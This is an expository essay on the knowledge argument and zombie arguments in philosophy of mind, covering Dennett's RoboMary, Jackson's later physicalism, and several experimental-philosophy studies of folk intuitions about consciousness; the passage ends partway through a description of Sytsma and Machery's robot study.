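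Dennett wanted to show that the usual ending doesn't prove that Mary learns something. He did not claim to have proved that she learns nothing. He thought readers do not follow Jackson's instructions, because nobody can picture a person who has all the physical information. They picture someone who knows a great deal, perhaps everything scientists know today, and that person would of course learn something. Dennett compared this to imagining that Mary is very rich in order to work out what would follow if she owned everything.

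Dennett also sketched how she might do it. Suppose Mary can at least tell that the colour in front of her is not yellow, because she notices that she lacks some reaction that only yellow would produce. Dennett thought that if she can use one reaction to rule out yellow, she can identify the colour, because she knows all the reactions that colours produce.

Dennett's account has two weaknesses. First, Robinson (2016) argues in *Dennett's denial of Mary's ignorance* that it credits Mary with knowledge of her current brain state that she does not have. Her notes describe what blue does to her neurons, but she cannot tell by introspection what her neurons are doing. She could use a brain scanner, but then she would identify blue much as someone identifies a poison with a test kit. Second, even if she names the colour correctly without a scanner, that doesn't show that she knew beforehand what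 it would look like.

In *Sweet Dreams*, Dennett (2005) later complained that most readers had missed the point of the banana. He had meant that Mary worked out in advance exactly what it would be like for her to see blue. Robinson had first charged in 1993 that this requires her to know every particular thing going on in her brain, which Dennett denied. When an imaginary opponent asks how Mary managed it, Dennett answers that she deduced it in a proof of 4,765 steps for red, and that green then took only another 300. When the opponent objects that there are no such proofs, Dennett asks how the opponent knows this.

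Dennett was joking, but he also had a serious complaint. George Graham and Terry Horgan had written that "surely" Mary would be surprised and delighted, and he wanted an argument for this from premises that both sides accept. William Lycan argued that knowledge of what blue is like is ineffable, or at least very hard to put into words without falling back on "it's like *this*", and that nobody can deduce it from impersonal scientific information. Dennett replied that "very hard" is not enough to show that Mary couldn't deduce it, since she can read ten billion words as easily as other people read twenty-five. A few words can tell someone who has never seen or touched a triangle what to expect, and he thought that a few thousand can do a fair job for Paris by moonlight. He asked why no number of words should be enough for red.

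One possible answer is that a triangle can be described because it has parts, and we can state how they are related. If what red is like has no such structure, a longer description will not convey it. Dennett thought it does have structure, because he took the richness of seeing red to consist entirely in an enormous set of dispositions to react, recognise and compare. If he is right, only the length of the description prevents Mary from learning what red is like. But the banana example will not persuade readers who do not already share this view of experience. Robinson had distinguished between knowing how one would react to red and knowing what red is like, and Dennett answered that nobody had yet explained or defended the difference.

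Dennett's diagnosis is that readers go wrong because nobody can imagine complete physical knowledge. Byrne points out that, if so, Jackson's story at least shows that the correct physical account of colour vision is too complicated to imagine. Byrne is mildly surprised that Dennett would let an intuition pump establish even that.

### RoboMary

Dennett then tried to show how Mary could succeed, reimagining her as a robot so that he could describe each step. RoboMary is a Mark 19 robot with the usual internal equipment for colour vision, but her cameras are black-and-white. While she waits for colour cameras, she learns everything about how Mark 19s see colour, including the code in which they all register a million different shades. She can bring coloured objects into her cell, show them to other Mark 19s and record their internal and external responses.

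In the unlocked version, RoboMary is free to alter what goes into her visual system. She writes a program that looks up the normal colour of each thing she sees and adds the code numbers for that colour to the right pixels. When she points her black-and-white cameras at a ripe banana, her visual system receives the same numbers it would get from colour cameras. Dennett expected critics to call this cheating, since she seems to have given herself an experience of yellow. He replied that RoboMary is only using her imagination, and that Jackson's Mary is allowed to use hers however she likes.

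Dennett had already described a similar problem with the human Mary. Suppose that after hours of trying she happens to imagine red, checks this against everything she knows, and picks out the red one from three coloured circles. One can say that she worked out what red is like without seeing it, or that by imagining red she had an experience of red, which is what Jackson's defenders think she needs. Dennett said that if they count nothing as knowing what red is like unless it also counts as having the experience, the long debate has been about a definition.

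The locked version removes the option of imagining colours. Now the registers that hold the colour code for each pixel accept only shades of grey, whether RoboMary is seeing something or imagining it. She proceeds as follows:

1. She builds a model of herself from the outside, as she might model any other robot, but with a colour system that is not locked.
2. She looks at a ripe tomato, which appears grey to her, and records the thousands of temporary settings that this produces in the rest of her system. Dennett calls the whole set state A.
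3. She works out what state the model would go into on seeing the same tomato in colour. This is state B.
4. She lists every difference between A and B, makes the adjustments, and so puts herself into state B.

State B is the state that an experience of red would normally have left her in, with all the same dispositions to recognise, compare and remember, but it is not itself an experience of red. Dennett concludes that she now knows what it is like for her to see a red tomato, although she has never seen or imagined one in colour.

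In *Phenomenal Knowledge Without Experience*, Alter accepts that RoboMary ends up knowing what red is like but denies that this affects the knowledge argument. Jackson's defenders need not claim that a person must see colours to know what they are like. David Hume had already suggested that someone could work out a missing shade of blue from its neighbours. In Dennett's own Swamp Mary case, lightning happens to rearrange Mary's brain into the state that seeing a rose would have left it in, and Alter agrees that she too would know what red is like. The disputed premise is that nobody can deduce what red is like from the physical truths. For Alter, RoboMary does not refute this premise, because she used her physical knowledge to find out which state to put herself into and then learned what red is like by entering that state, not by deduction.

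Alter compares two people who learn that the angles of a trapezoid add up to 360 degrees. The first proves it from Euclid's axioms. The second uses a device, supplied by a neuroscientist from the future, that puts the user's brain into the state of someone who knows the answer, but it works only on people who have just spent a few seconds thinking about the axioms. Both people need the axioms, but only the first deduces anything from them. Alter thinks RoboMary is like the second person. More generally, if the state that Mary or her robot counterpart enters already contains the information about what red is like, she has not deduced that information from physics. If the state does not contain it, it is hard to see how entering that state helps her.

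Alter and Sven Walter had raised the objection with Dennett while his paper was still in draft. He replied that they relied on an "improbable and extravagant distinction" between pure deduction and other ways of using one's knowledge to enlighten oneself. He added a story about Rosemary, Mary's daughter, who has her mother's knowledge and normal colour experience, and who finds it hard to imagine not knowing what red is like. He said her difficulty is psychological and not a gap in her knowledge. Alter grants this but does not see how it makes the distinction improbable.

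Alter is right that RoboMary does not refute the non-deducibility claim. The claim is about whether someone could deduce what red is like, and RoboMary finds out some other way. But Alter's reason for thinking that Mary could not make the deduction is that this "remains intuitively plausible", which is the kind of judgement that Dennett refused to take on trust. Neither of them has shown whether the deduction is possible.

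Jackson's example of water suggests why it is so hard to show whether Mary could deduce what seeing red is like. The deduction about water works because to be water is to play a certain role, so someone who knows what plays the role knows where the water is. A functionalist thinks that to be an experience of red is also to play a role, and Mary knows everything about roles. On that view, the deduction might be possible. Someone who thinks that a state could play the whole role and still feel different, or feel like nothing, will say that it is impossible. *What RoboDennett still doesn't know* (2005), another reply to Dennett, also traces the flaw in his reasoning to functionalism, particularly his view that nothing settles what having an experience amounts to. So people's verdicts on RoboMary may depend mostly on whether they were already functionalists.

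### Jackson changes his mind

Jackson originally concluded, in 1982, that qualia are epiphenomenal, meaning that the brain produces them but they have no effects on the physical world. Dennett pointed out the strange consequence that someone whose qualia suddenly vanished would go on insisting that they were there. The same reasoning applies to Mary. If what she discovers is epiphenomenal, it plays no part in making her say "So that's what red looks like!", and she would say it even if there were nothing non-physical to discover. Her exclamation is therefore poor evidence for anything epiphenomenal.

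In the late 1990s Jackson gave up the knowledge argument and became a physicalist. Byrne reports that Jackson came to agree with Lewis and Nemirow that Mary acquires abilities, but for different reasons. Jackson wrote that he could not see how anyone could have known they were right without representationalism, the view that what an experience is like is wholly a matter of how it represents the world. On this view, when Mary looks at a tomato, her experience represents it as red and has no extra quality for her to discover. She gains the ability to represent things in this way, and to recognise, remember and imagine doing so.

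Jackson still thought that something important happens to Mary, but he changed his account of what it is because of a general theory of experience, not an overlooked detail in the story. When someone still feels inclined to believe something they no longer believe, the inclination might be a response to something real that their theory has missed. It might also be an illusion, like the bent look of a pencil in water. The strength of the inclination doesn't help anyone decide between these explanations, because it would be strong in either case.

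### Asking other people

Jackson relied on what seemed obvious to him and, he hoped, to his readers. In *Who knows what Mary knew?*, Gregory, Hendrickx and Turner (2022) presented a version of the story to members of the general US population, and 82.1% judged that Mary does not know what it is like to see red before she sees it. The judgement was widespread in all the demographic groups they compared.

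The result shows that the judgement does not come from training in philosophy. Dennett said that almost everyone, including the shrewdest philosophers, imagines the case this way, so the result does not count against him. To test his diagnosis, researchers would have to vary how fully people grasp what Mary knows and see whether the judgement weakens. Gregory and colleagues' result also does not favour Jackson over Lewis or Loar, because Lewis and Loar agree that Mary in her room does not know what red is like.

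In *The "Hard Problem of Consciousness" Arises from Human Psychology*, the psychologist Iris Berent (2023) proposes that the story gets its force from two habits of thought. One is intuitive dualism, an unspoken tendency to think of the mind as separate from the body. Berent thinks this tendency comes in degrees. Knowledge and belief seem especially separate from the body, while seeing seems more bodily because people do it with their eyes. The other habit is essentialism, the tendency to think that living things have an inner essence, which people locate in the body. Mary's first sight of red would then seem momentous because it seems to change her body, while her years of study would seem less momentous because knowledge hardly seems bodily at all.

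Berent contrasted this with what she calls the ontological account, which holds that people find Mary's experience significant because they recognise that it is not physical. If so, she reasoned, people should not expect the experience to show up in Mary's brain, and those who find it most significant should expect this least. She recruited adult native English speakers through the website Prolific and asked them to rate, from 1 to 7, how transformative an experience was and how likely it was to show up in a brain scan.

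| Experiment | What participants compared | People in the analysis | Correlation between the two ratings for Mary's conscious sight of red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mary sees red; a billiards player learns the laws of motion | 25 | 0.36 (p = 0.08) |
| 2 | Mary sees red; a painter learns the science of colour | 57 | 0.48 |
| 3 | Mary sees a red rose clearly; it flashes by too fast for her to notice | 29 | 0.51 |
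| 4 | As in experiment 3, with added questions about minds and bodies | 56 | 0.63 |
| 5 | Mary and the billiards player; two matched AI systems | 28 | Not measured |

In the first experiment, the billiards player, Jack, already has a perfect feel for how balls move and then takes a crash course in physics. Participants rated Mary's experience as transformative and Jack's new knowledge as not transformative, and the difference was large (d = 1.2, where 0.8 already counts as large). They expected Mary's sight of red to show up in a brain scan, but were undecided about whether her expertise would make her scan differ from that of a twin sister who knew nothing about colour vision. Years of study must change the brain somehow, so their indecision is good evidence that people think of knowledge as rather disembodied. The second experiment gave a similar result with Susan, a painter of red roses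 who learns the science behind her work.

Berent then compared Mary seeing the rose consciously with Mary seeing it so briefly that she would say she had seen nothing, although she would afterwards recognise the word "rose" more quickly. Participants thought the conscious experience was more transformative and more likely to show up in her brain. The fourth experiment repeated this comparison and added questions about 80 traits, half of them to do with knowledge and thought. Participants judged whether some of the traits would appear in an exact replica of a person's body and whether others would survive in an afterlife. They considered traits to do with knowledge and thought less likely than other traits to appear in the replica, but more likely to survive death. Those who expected traits unrelated to knowledge and thought to appear in the replica also tended to find Mary's experience more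 transformative (r = 0.32).

People who gave higher ratings for Mary's brain also said more often that traits would survive in an afterlife. The idea that people think of her experience as bodily cannot explain this. Berent suspects that some people tend to answer "yes" and give high ratings. After she controlled for this tendency, the link between the brain ratings and the replica answers remained. In the fifth experiment, participants did not rate either kind of change as transformative for an AI system. Berent had predicted this because people do not usually credit machines with an essence.

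A reviewer worried that seeing colour for the first time is just a bigger and more emotional change than taking a course. Berent replied that the third and fourth experiments do not compare seeing with learning. But seeing a rose is also a much bigger event for Mary than having one flash past unnoticed, so the worry still applies.

Berent acknowledges several limits. The experiments do not show that dualism or essentialism causes the judgements. They deal with only one story and the contrast between perception and knowledge, and all the participants came from large-scale societies. The predictions for the rival account also depend on assumptions that Chalmers never stated, including that people find Mary's experience transformative because they take it to be non-physical.

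The last limit matters most, because a property dualist can hold that every experience goes with some change in the brain, and so would also expect Mary's scan to look different after she sees red. People who say that it would look different have therefore not said that her experience is physical. They may think that she also learns something she could not have learned from any scan. Calling an experience transformative also doesn't imply that it teaches someone a new truth, which the knowledge argument requires.

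In a later commentary, *Consciousness isn't "hard"*, Berent (2024) draws the stronger conclusion that people's intuitions cannot reflect what consciousness is, because people treat it as separable from the body when they think about zombies and as bodily when they think about Mary. Berent allows that the results do not settle what consciousness is. But none of the five experiments included a zombie, and the two judgements do not conflict. Someone who believes that experience depends on the brain through a law of nature that could have been different will expect Mary's experience to show up in a scan, and will also think that a physical duplicate of her could have lacked it.

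## Zombies and what can be conceived

If the laws that connect experience with the brain could have been different, Mary could have had a zombie duplicate, who would look at a tomato and say "So that's what red looks like!" without experiencing red or anything else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Zombies* distinguishes these zombies from the ones in films and witchcraft, because they are physically identical to human beings. If someone pricks a zombie with a pin, it flinches and complains, since its nerves and muscles work as a person's do, but it feels nothing.

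Keith Campbell described an "imitation man" of this kind in 1970, and Robert Kirk first used the word "zombie" for one in 1974. Chalmers made zombies famous in *The Conscious Mind* (1996). Hardly anyone believes they exist, and Chalmers thinks the laws of nature probably rule them out. His argument requires only that zombies could have existed if those laws had been different.

### The argument

Let P be all the physical truths about the world, and let Q be some truth about experience, for instance that someone is in pain.

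1. It is conceivable that P is true and Q is false.
2. If this is conceivable in the right way, it is possible.
3. If it is possible, physicalism is false.
4. So physicalism is false.

"Possible" here means metaphysically possible, which covers any way things could have been, even if only under other laws of nature. A stone that falls upwards is possible in this sense, but a married bachelor is not. The third premise is the least disputed, because a world with all the physical truths of this one but no pain would differ from it without differing physically, which physicalism rules out. Daniel Stoljar points out that a much smaller difference would also refute physicalism, for example if coffee could taste slightly different to two physically identical people.

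The first premise is closely related to Jackson's claim about what Mary could deduce. If a good enough reasoner could deduce Q from P, then P without Q would contain a contradiction, perhaps a well-hidden one. So anyone who thinks Mary could work out what seeing red is like has to say that zombies only appear to be conceivable.

### What counts as conceiving

Chalmers distinguishes several kinds of conceivability because he accepts that people can conceive of impossible things if they are careless. A statement is negatively conceivable if reasoning alone does not rule it out. It is positively conceivable if someone can imagine a coherent situation in which it would be true. For example, a person may find no contradiction in a claim about very large numbers but be unable to imagine anything that would make it true, so they have conceived of it only negatively.

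Positive and negative conceivability can each be prima facie or ideal. Someone who knows little geometry may see nothing wrong with a right-angled triangle that violates Pythagoras's theorem. The triangle is prima facie conceivable for that person, but not ideally conceivable, because better reasoning would expose the contradiction. Chalmers bases conclusions about possibility on ideal conceivability, and he considers positive conceivability a better guide than negative.

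*Zombie Intuitions* (Fischer and Sytsma 2021) divides his procedure into two stages. In the first stage, a thinker tries to imagine the situation, supposes that it is actual, and judges whether the statement would then be true. If the thinker still accepts this judgement after reflection, the statement is prima facie conceivable. In the second, philosophers look for anything that would defeat the judgement, such as a hidden contradiction or a reason to think that the person imagined something else. Fischer and Sytsma add that a psychological explanation could also defeat the judgement by showing that it came from an unreliable source.

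The intuition enters in the first stage. A mental picture of a zombie eating breakfast is the same as a picture of a person eating breakfast, so only the thinker's judgement makes it a picture of a zombie. Murillo-Lara (2023), in *Leaving the Dream Behind*, objects that Chalmers relies too much on interpretation. On Chalmers's account, one can imagine the nucleus of an atom splitting, which nobody could see, by picturing something suitable and interpreting it correctly. Murillo-Lara asks what limits such interpretation, since someone could picture a pellet breaking and call it a nucleus. A physicist can at least check the interpretation against a theory of what nuclei are and how they split, but there is no agreed theory of experience that could be used to check whether the figure at breakfast lacks it.

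Ideal conceivability raises a different difficulty, which Murillo-Lara takes from Fraga. An ideal reasoner with some cognitive limits might also miss a contradiction in the zombie story. If the reasoner has no limits, it is unclear how ordinary people could know what they would find. Chalmers can answer that people also rely on their best reasoning in mathematics without being ideal reasoners. But mathematicians often have proofs, whereas his case for the zombie is mainly that the description seems coherent and nobody has found a contradiction.

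### Zimboes and the zombic hunch

Dennett thought that people who claim to conceive of zombies fail to do so. In "The Unimagined Preposterousness of Zombies" (1995), he wrote that they "invariably underestimate the task of conception" and end up imagining something that violates their own definition. He compared them to someone who claims to imagine removing a person's health while leaving every bodily function and power intact. He thought that consciousness, like health, is not a further ingredient that one could take away.

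People who imagine a zombie often leave out how much it would have to know about itself. A person notices being in pain, remembers it, compares it with yesterday's pain and wonders whether to mention it. A physical duplicate must have internal states that perform the same functions. Dennett called a zombie that monitors its own states a zimbo. If someone asks a zimbo whether it is conscious, it checks its own states and says that of course it is. It could be moved by a sunset, take offence at being called a zombie, and write a book about the hard problem. Dennett wrote that zimboes "thinkZ" they are conscious, and that they are supposed to be wrong "in ways that neither they nor we could ever discover". Anyone who pictures a blank creature with nothing to say about its inner life has therefore not pictured a physical duplicate of a person.

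McDermott (2013) similarly argues in *The Obvious Argument for the Inconceivability of Zombies* that anyone who examines the concept of a zombie carefully will fail to keep experience out of it and will find that it is the concept of a person. On this view, zombies are conceivable only in the trivial sense that people are.

The zimbo makes the zombie harder to imagine but does not reveal a contradiction, because a creature can, without contradiction, be wrong about itself in a way that nobody can detect. A bigger problem for Chalmers is that if physical causes are enough to make a zimbo write a book about consciousness, they are enough to explain why he wrote his. Critics add that he would then be right about his experience only by luck. Michael Lynch asks how anyone could be sure of not being a zombie if zombies falsely believe that they are conscious. He thinks it more reasonable to deny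 that zombies are possible than to doubt one's own consciousness.

Chalmers has answers to both objections. In *The Conscious Mind* he wrote of the zombie that "I can discern no contradiction in the description", and he thought those who disagree should identify one. A mile-high unicycle also seems coherent, and anyone who called it logically impossible would have to give a reason. He also offered a way to conceive of a zombie without imagining a whole brain at once. He imagined silicon chips, or a very large population of people with radios, organised to work just as a brain's neurons do. Many people can imagine such a system having no experience. Chalmers argued that the idea of a neuron implies experience no more than the idea of a chip does, so a duplicate made of neurons could coherently lack experience too.

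Dennett would vary the same details in this story as he did in the Chinese Room, since a crowd with radios is large and slow and contains people the reader can identify with. Functionalists will also say that such a system has experience. The argument from silicon will therefore persuade only people who already think that organisation is not enough for experience.

Chalmers agrees that a zimbo would insist that it is conscious, since a zombie would say everything a person says. But he denies that a zombie has the same evidence as a person, because a person who believes "I am in pain" may have a pain that justifies the belief, while the zombie's belief is false. The zimbo would give the same answer, word for word, so the answer works only if an experience can justify a belief in a way that makes no difference to what the brain does.

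Dennett admitted in *Sweet Dreams* that he could feel the pull of the idea that a conscious person really differs from a perfect zombie, which he called the zombic hunch. He expected that people would one day still feel that mechanistic theories leave something out but would treat the feeling as an illusion, like the apparent movement of the sun. If he is right, a physicalist can reject the hunch while still feeling it. But astronomers can explain why the sun would appear to move even if only the Earth did, and they have plenty of other evidence that it is the Earth that moves. Dennett's comparison assumes that consciousness will be explained equally well. Until it is, the hunch's persistence neither confirms nor discredits it.

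### Conceivable but impossible

Many physicalists accept that zombies are conceivable but deny that they are therefore possible. They argue that people can conceive of a brain state without its pain in the same way that they could once conceive of water not being H2O, although that was never possible.

Chalmers replies that people who conceived of water without H2O were conceiving of a possible world, where some other clear liquid filled the lakes, but were wrong to call that liquid water. He thinks this kind of mistake is impossible with pain because, as Saul Kripke argued, anything that feels like pain is pain. So someone who conceives of a world where nothing feels like pain is conceiving of a world without pain. Chalmers needs the physical terms in P to rule out this kind of mistake too, and Murillo-Lara doubts whether he has shown that they do. Stephen Yablo describes himself as "braced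 for the information that is going to make zombies inconceivable", though he has no idea what form it will take.

Physicalists also need to explain why zombies seem possible if they are not. They usually say that the concepts people acquire by having experiences, like the one Mary gains when she sees red, are independent of their physical concepts, so the idea of a zombie contains no contradiction for them to find. Chalmers objects with a dilemma. If one can conceive of P without creatures having these special concepts, then the concepts are as hard to explain physically as experience is. If one cannot, then zombies have the concepts too. But zombies do not know what people know about experience, so the concepts would not explain how people come to know it.

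David Papineau answers that zombies might be related to some unfelt counterpart of experience, which he calls "schmonscious", just as people are related to experience. Murillo-Lara instead argues that zombies lack some of our beliefs, because a true belief that one is in pain requires a pain to cause and justify it. A zombie would then differ from a person psychologically, and its failure to share human knowledge would not count against the physicalist's account of the concepts. This position is consistent for someone who already thinks that physical duplicates must share all their mental states, but it doesn't give anyone else a reason to think so.

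Richard Brown attacks the second premise by using the same reasoning against dualism. He describes shombies, which are conscious physical duplicates of people with nothing non-physical about them. If shombies are conceivable and conceivability is a guide to possibility, then a purely physical creature can be conscious, which counts against dualism. Zombies and shombies cannot both be possible in the way the two arguments require. Chalmers therefore has to say that shombies are not conceivable in the demanding sense, although many people would report that they can easily conceive of one. A physicalist can then try to discount reports of conceiving zombies on the same grounds that he uses to discount those reports.

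### The other meaning of "zombie"

Chalmers told his readers that his zombies are unlike the ones in Hollywood films. Fischer and Sytsma suspected that this warning does not work. When people read a word, they automatically call to mind the features that usually go with it. "Tomato" makes them think of something red, and if the text says the tomato is green, they normally suppress that thought. Fischer and Sytsma argue that suppression is less complete when a word has one very dominant sense and a rarer sense that keeps some of the usual features but requires people to drop others. The features that people keep help reactivate the ones they should have dropped. Fischer and Sytsma call this linguistic salience bias.

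Philosophical zombies lack experience, like the zombies of fiction, but they do not have rotting bodies or eat human flesh. According to the theory, a reader who learns that a creature behaves just like a person should infer that it is conscious. The word "zombie" weakens that inference, making it easier for the reader to accept that something could be physically just like a person and feel nothing.

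Fischer and Sytsma first checked that "zombie" meets the three conditions. In their first study, of a large collection of American English, the nouns most often near "zombie" were "apocalypse" and "movie", and "philosophical" appeared near it slightly less often than "Nazi" did. In the second, the closest words to "zombie" in a statistical model of word meanings were "undead", "vampire" and "ghoul". In the third, two coders sorted 500 sentences from the collection and 500 written by 50 volunteers according to the sense of "zombie" they used. The film sense accounted for about 81% of the classifiable sentences in the first set and 82% in the second, and the philosophical sense for less than half a percent in either.

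Four surveys then measured what people associate with zombies.

- In the first, 79 people rated how typical 32 features were. Rotting bodies averaged 6.14 out of 7 and singing 1.51.
- In the second, 213 people rated how plausible it was that various beings were conscious. They found it very plausible for beings with bodies and behaviour like ours (d = 0.99 above the midpoint of the scale) and implausible for zombies (d = 1.05 below it). On some phrasings they rated zombies lower than geraniums.
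- In the third, 97 people judged being capable of conscious experience about as untypical of zombies as being alive.
- In the fourth, 91 people judged being incapable of it about as typical of zombies as moving stiffly.

Fischer and Sytsma could not simply ask people whether zombies are conceivable. When they tried this with 58 people, using the word "duplicate", answers about whether the story was conceivable barely correlated with answers about whether it was contradictory (r = -0.04), and 17% of participants said it was both.

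For the main experiment, they recruited people through Google advertisements for a free personality test. The participants were native English speakers raised in North America, aged 16 or over, with little or no training in philosophy. Of the 638 who qualified, 247 passed the checks on attention and comprehension. These 247 read about future scientists who scan a person's body and brain and build an exact copy, molecule by molecule. The copy behaves just like the original, but "all is dark inside". The copy was called a "zombie" for 122 people and a "duplicate" for the other 125. Everyone then rated statements about it from 1 (totally disagree) to 7 (totally agree).

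Average agreement with the three clearest statements about consciousness was 5.02 for the duplicate and 4.20 for the zombie, a medium-sized difference (d = 0.50). The difference was smaller (d = 0.26) for a fourth statement, that there is something it would feel like to be the creature, and earlier answers suggested that many people did not understand the phrase. Participants were also somewhat more inclined to agree that the "zombie" would have a rotting body and eat people (d = 0.37), although in the story its body was just like the original's.

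To conceive of a zombie, a person must accept that it is physically and behaviourally like a human but lacks experience. Fischer and Sytsma therefore looked separately at the 188 people who said outright that the copy had the same kind of brain as the original and did not behave differently. The table shows the share of this group who disagreed with each statement about consciousness.

| Statement rejected | "Zombie" (93 people) | "Duplicate" (95 people) | p (one-sided) |
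|---|---|---|---|
| It would be capable of having conscious experiences | 32.3% | 20.0% | 0.04 |
| It would have an inner mental life, including feelings and emotions | 39.8% | 20.0% | 0.003 |
| It would be sentient and experience its surroundings and sensations | 31.2% | 15.8% | 0.01 |
| There is something it would feel like to be it | 31.2% | 22.1% | 0.107 |

In a two-sided test, the first difference would narrowly miss significance at the usual 5% level, but the second and third would remain significant. Participants who were more religious were slightly less inclined to call the copy conscious under either name (r = -0.15 overall). Education and scientific training made no detectable difference.

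Fischer and Sytsma conclude that the bias accounts for up to half of the apparent conceivability of zombies when a thought experiment uses the word "zombie". The finding about rotting bodies is good evidence that the film sense of the word influences how people understand the philosophical one. It is less clear that this influence explains the whole difference in judgements about consciousness. In the second survey, participants had found it plausible that a being could be conscious even if everything inside it was dark (d = 0.43 above the midpoint), perhaps because they took "dark" to mean gloomy. In the main experiment, people may have worked out what the metaphor meant from the word "zombie". If so, some of those who read "duplicate" instead never understood that they were supposed to imagine a creature without experience.

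### The argument without the word

Chalmers's argument about P and Q does not use the word "zombie", so the bias alone cannot refute it. Between 15% and 22% of the participants also denied that the "duplicate" was conscious, although they had not read the word "zombie".

Fischer and Sytsma also argue that, in these cases, the participants are peers who had much the same information, and that one should give up a judgement based on so little information when most of one's peers independently disagree. They answer the worry about the metaphor by saying that more literal wording does no better. In a study by Anthony Peressini, only 8% of undergraduates accepted that there could be a procedure that removed someone's inner experience without affecting the brain, and only 12% accepted that there could be a person physically and behaviourally identical to them with no inner experience.

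But Peressini asked what was possible, and many philosophers think that zombies are conceivable but impossible. The main experiment has a similar problem. Fischer and Sytsma asked what a copy made by future scientists would be like, and even Chalmers would expect such a copy to be conscious, because he thinks that the laws of nature connect experience with brains like ours. Someone who gives that answer has missed or rejected the instruction to imagine a copy without experience, but has not necessarily tried to imagine one and failed. Fischer and Sytsma reasonably avoided stating the instruction literally, because participants might then have repeated it without thinking. As a result, they cannot tell how many people found the idea incoherent.

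Their results do more damage to the idea that anyone who hears the zombie story will find it coherent, which philosophers sometimes write as if they believe. Most people in this experiment did not give the answer that idea predicts, even with the help of the word "zombie". Chalmers's appeal to ideal conceivability depends on his own judgement that the description is coherent, not on what most people say after reading one paragraph. But a philosopher who has used the word "zombie" for decades might ask whether that judgement is as firm when the description is only "a physical duplicate without experience".

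### What philosophers say

Fischer and Sytsma suspect that the bias affects professional philosophers too. They cite an unpublished study in which philosophers showed broadly similar framing effects, but they did not repeat the comparison of "zombie" and "duplicate" with philosophers. In two large surveys, in 2009 and 2020, Chalmers and David Bourget asked philosophers whether zombies are inconceivable, conceivable but not metaphysically possible, or metaphysically possible (PhilPapers, *Survey questions*).

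| Answer | 2009 | 2020, comparable departments | 2020, everyone who answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inconceivable | 16.0% | 13.1% | 16.4% |
| Conceivable but not possible | 35.6% | 36.9% | 36.5% |
| Metaphysically possible | 23.3% | 19.9% | 24.4% |
| Other | 25.1% | 30.1% | 22.5% |

The last column covers a much wider group of philosophers and leaves out those who skipped the question or did not know the subject well enough. The middle column is the fairer comparison with 2009 because it covers similar departments and counts such respondents under "other". Views hardly changed by either measure. About 59% called zombies conceivable in 2009, and 57% or 61% did in 2020, depending on the column.

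The question is ambiguous about the kind of conceivability involved, so a philosopher who sees no obvious contradiction in zombies and one who claims to have imagined a zombie in detail would give the same answer. Even so, more philosophers reject Chalmers's second premise than his first, and more of those who find zombies conceivable think they are impossible than think they are possible.

In the same survey, 62.4% of respondents to a separate question said there is a hard problem of consciousness. That is far more than the 24.4% who think zombies are possible, so many philosophers must accept the hard problem without accepting the conclusion Chalmers draws from zombies. They may still accept the hard problem partly because they find zombies conceivable, in which case Fischer and Sytsma's challenge matters to them too.

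## Do people without philosophical training share these intuitions?

Philosophers who believe in phenomenal consciousness often say that its existence is obvious to everyone who has it. Wyrwa (2022) collects several examples in *Does the Folk Concept of Phenomenal Consciousness Exist?*, including Philip Goff's remark that almost everyone thinks there is something it is like to be a hamster and nothing it is like to be a rock. If these philosophers are right, people who have never read philosophy should recognise the felt side of experience, even if they have no name for it. The intuitions would look more like products of a theory if they turned up mainly among people who have studied philosophy or who grew up in one part of the world.

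If people without philosophical training turned out to lack the philosophers' intuitions, it would follow that having experiences is not enough to make someone notice anything puzzling about them, not that these people feel nothing. They might have experiences without ever having singled out what those experiences have in common, just as nearly all English speakers say "big red ball" rather than "red big ball", though few could state the rule they are following.

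### Asking without the word

Researchers cannot simply ask people about consciousness, because few people use the word in the philosophers' sense. In *Experimental Philosophy of Consciousness*, Reuter counted 21,011 uses of it in a large collection of American English, but roughly 13,000 came from academic articles and scientific blogs, and many of the others just meant being awake. In a database of conversations with children, Reuter found that the children used "hurt" 4,348 times but used a term for consciousness only once, when a nine-year-old was reading a story about a sick rabbit.

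Researchers therefore ask about particular states, such as pain or joy, and look at how people group them. Someone who attributes every kind of felt state to one creature and none to another probably has the general idea of a felt state, even without a word for it. In 2007 Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner asked more than 1,200 people to compare pairs of beings, such as whether a frog or a fetus is more capable of feeling hunger. People attributed hunger, fear, pain and pleasure to the same beings, and their judgments about thought, planning and memory formed a separate group. This division looks much like the philosophers' distinction between states that are felt and states that are merely about something.

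### Can a company feel regret?

In 2008, Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz studied how people attribute mental states to companies, which make plans and decisions but have no bodies of their own. They found that people often write that Microsoft intends or decides something but do not write that Microsoft feels happy. They then asked participants to rate sentences from 1 ("sounds weird") to 7 ("sounds natural"). By Reuter's account, "Acme Corporation intends to release a new product this January" averaged 6.3 and "Acme Corporation experiences great joy" averaged 3.7. The gap was wider between "Acme Corporation regrets its recent decision," which averaged 6.1, and "Acme Corporation feels regret," which averaged 2.8.

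Knobe and Prinz concluded that people distinguish felt mental states from others and consider what a thing is made of when they attribute felt ones. People do not seem to require flesh, though. Knobe and Prinz also described a chair that a sorceress had enchanted so that it could think, plan and complain. On average, people rated whether it could feel happy or sad at 5.6 out of 7, compared with 1.8 for the Acme Corporation. One explanation is that people resist attributing feelings to anything composed of other agents. Chalmers borrowed from Ned Block the example of a population linked by radio to work like a brain, and this resistance would also explain why so many people find it easy to imagine that such a population feels nothing. Their judgment about the population would then be a poor guide to whether silicon or neurons could lack experience.

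The regret sentences differ in more than the word "feels", because only one of them specifies what Acme regrets. In 2010, Adam Arico tested the two changes separately by asking people about sentences such as "McDonald's is upset", with and without "feeling" and with and without "about the court's ruling". Adding "feeling" made no difference to how natural the sentences sounded, but specifying what McDonald's was upset about made a large difference. People still found it odder to call McDonald's upset than to call a man named Donald upset, but mainly when the sentence didn't include a reason. Knobe and Prinz's best evidence that ordinary people treat feelings as a special class therefore mostly reflects how they worded their sentences.

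### A robot among coloured boxes

*Two Conceptions of Subjective Experience* (Sytsma and Machery 2009) argues that philosophers and ordinary people think of experience in markedly different ways. Some participants read stories about Jimmy, a simple robot that looks nothing like a person, and others read the same stories about a human being. In one story, someone tells Jimmy to put the red box in front of the door, and he picks it out from a blue one and a green one. In another, the red box gives him an electric shock, and he will not touch it again. Participants then answered "Did Jimmy see red?" or "Did Jimmy feel pain?", or the equivalent question about the human, on a scale from 1 ("clearly no") through 4 ("not sure") to 7 ("clearly yes").

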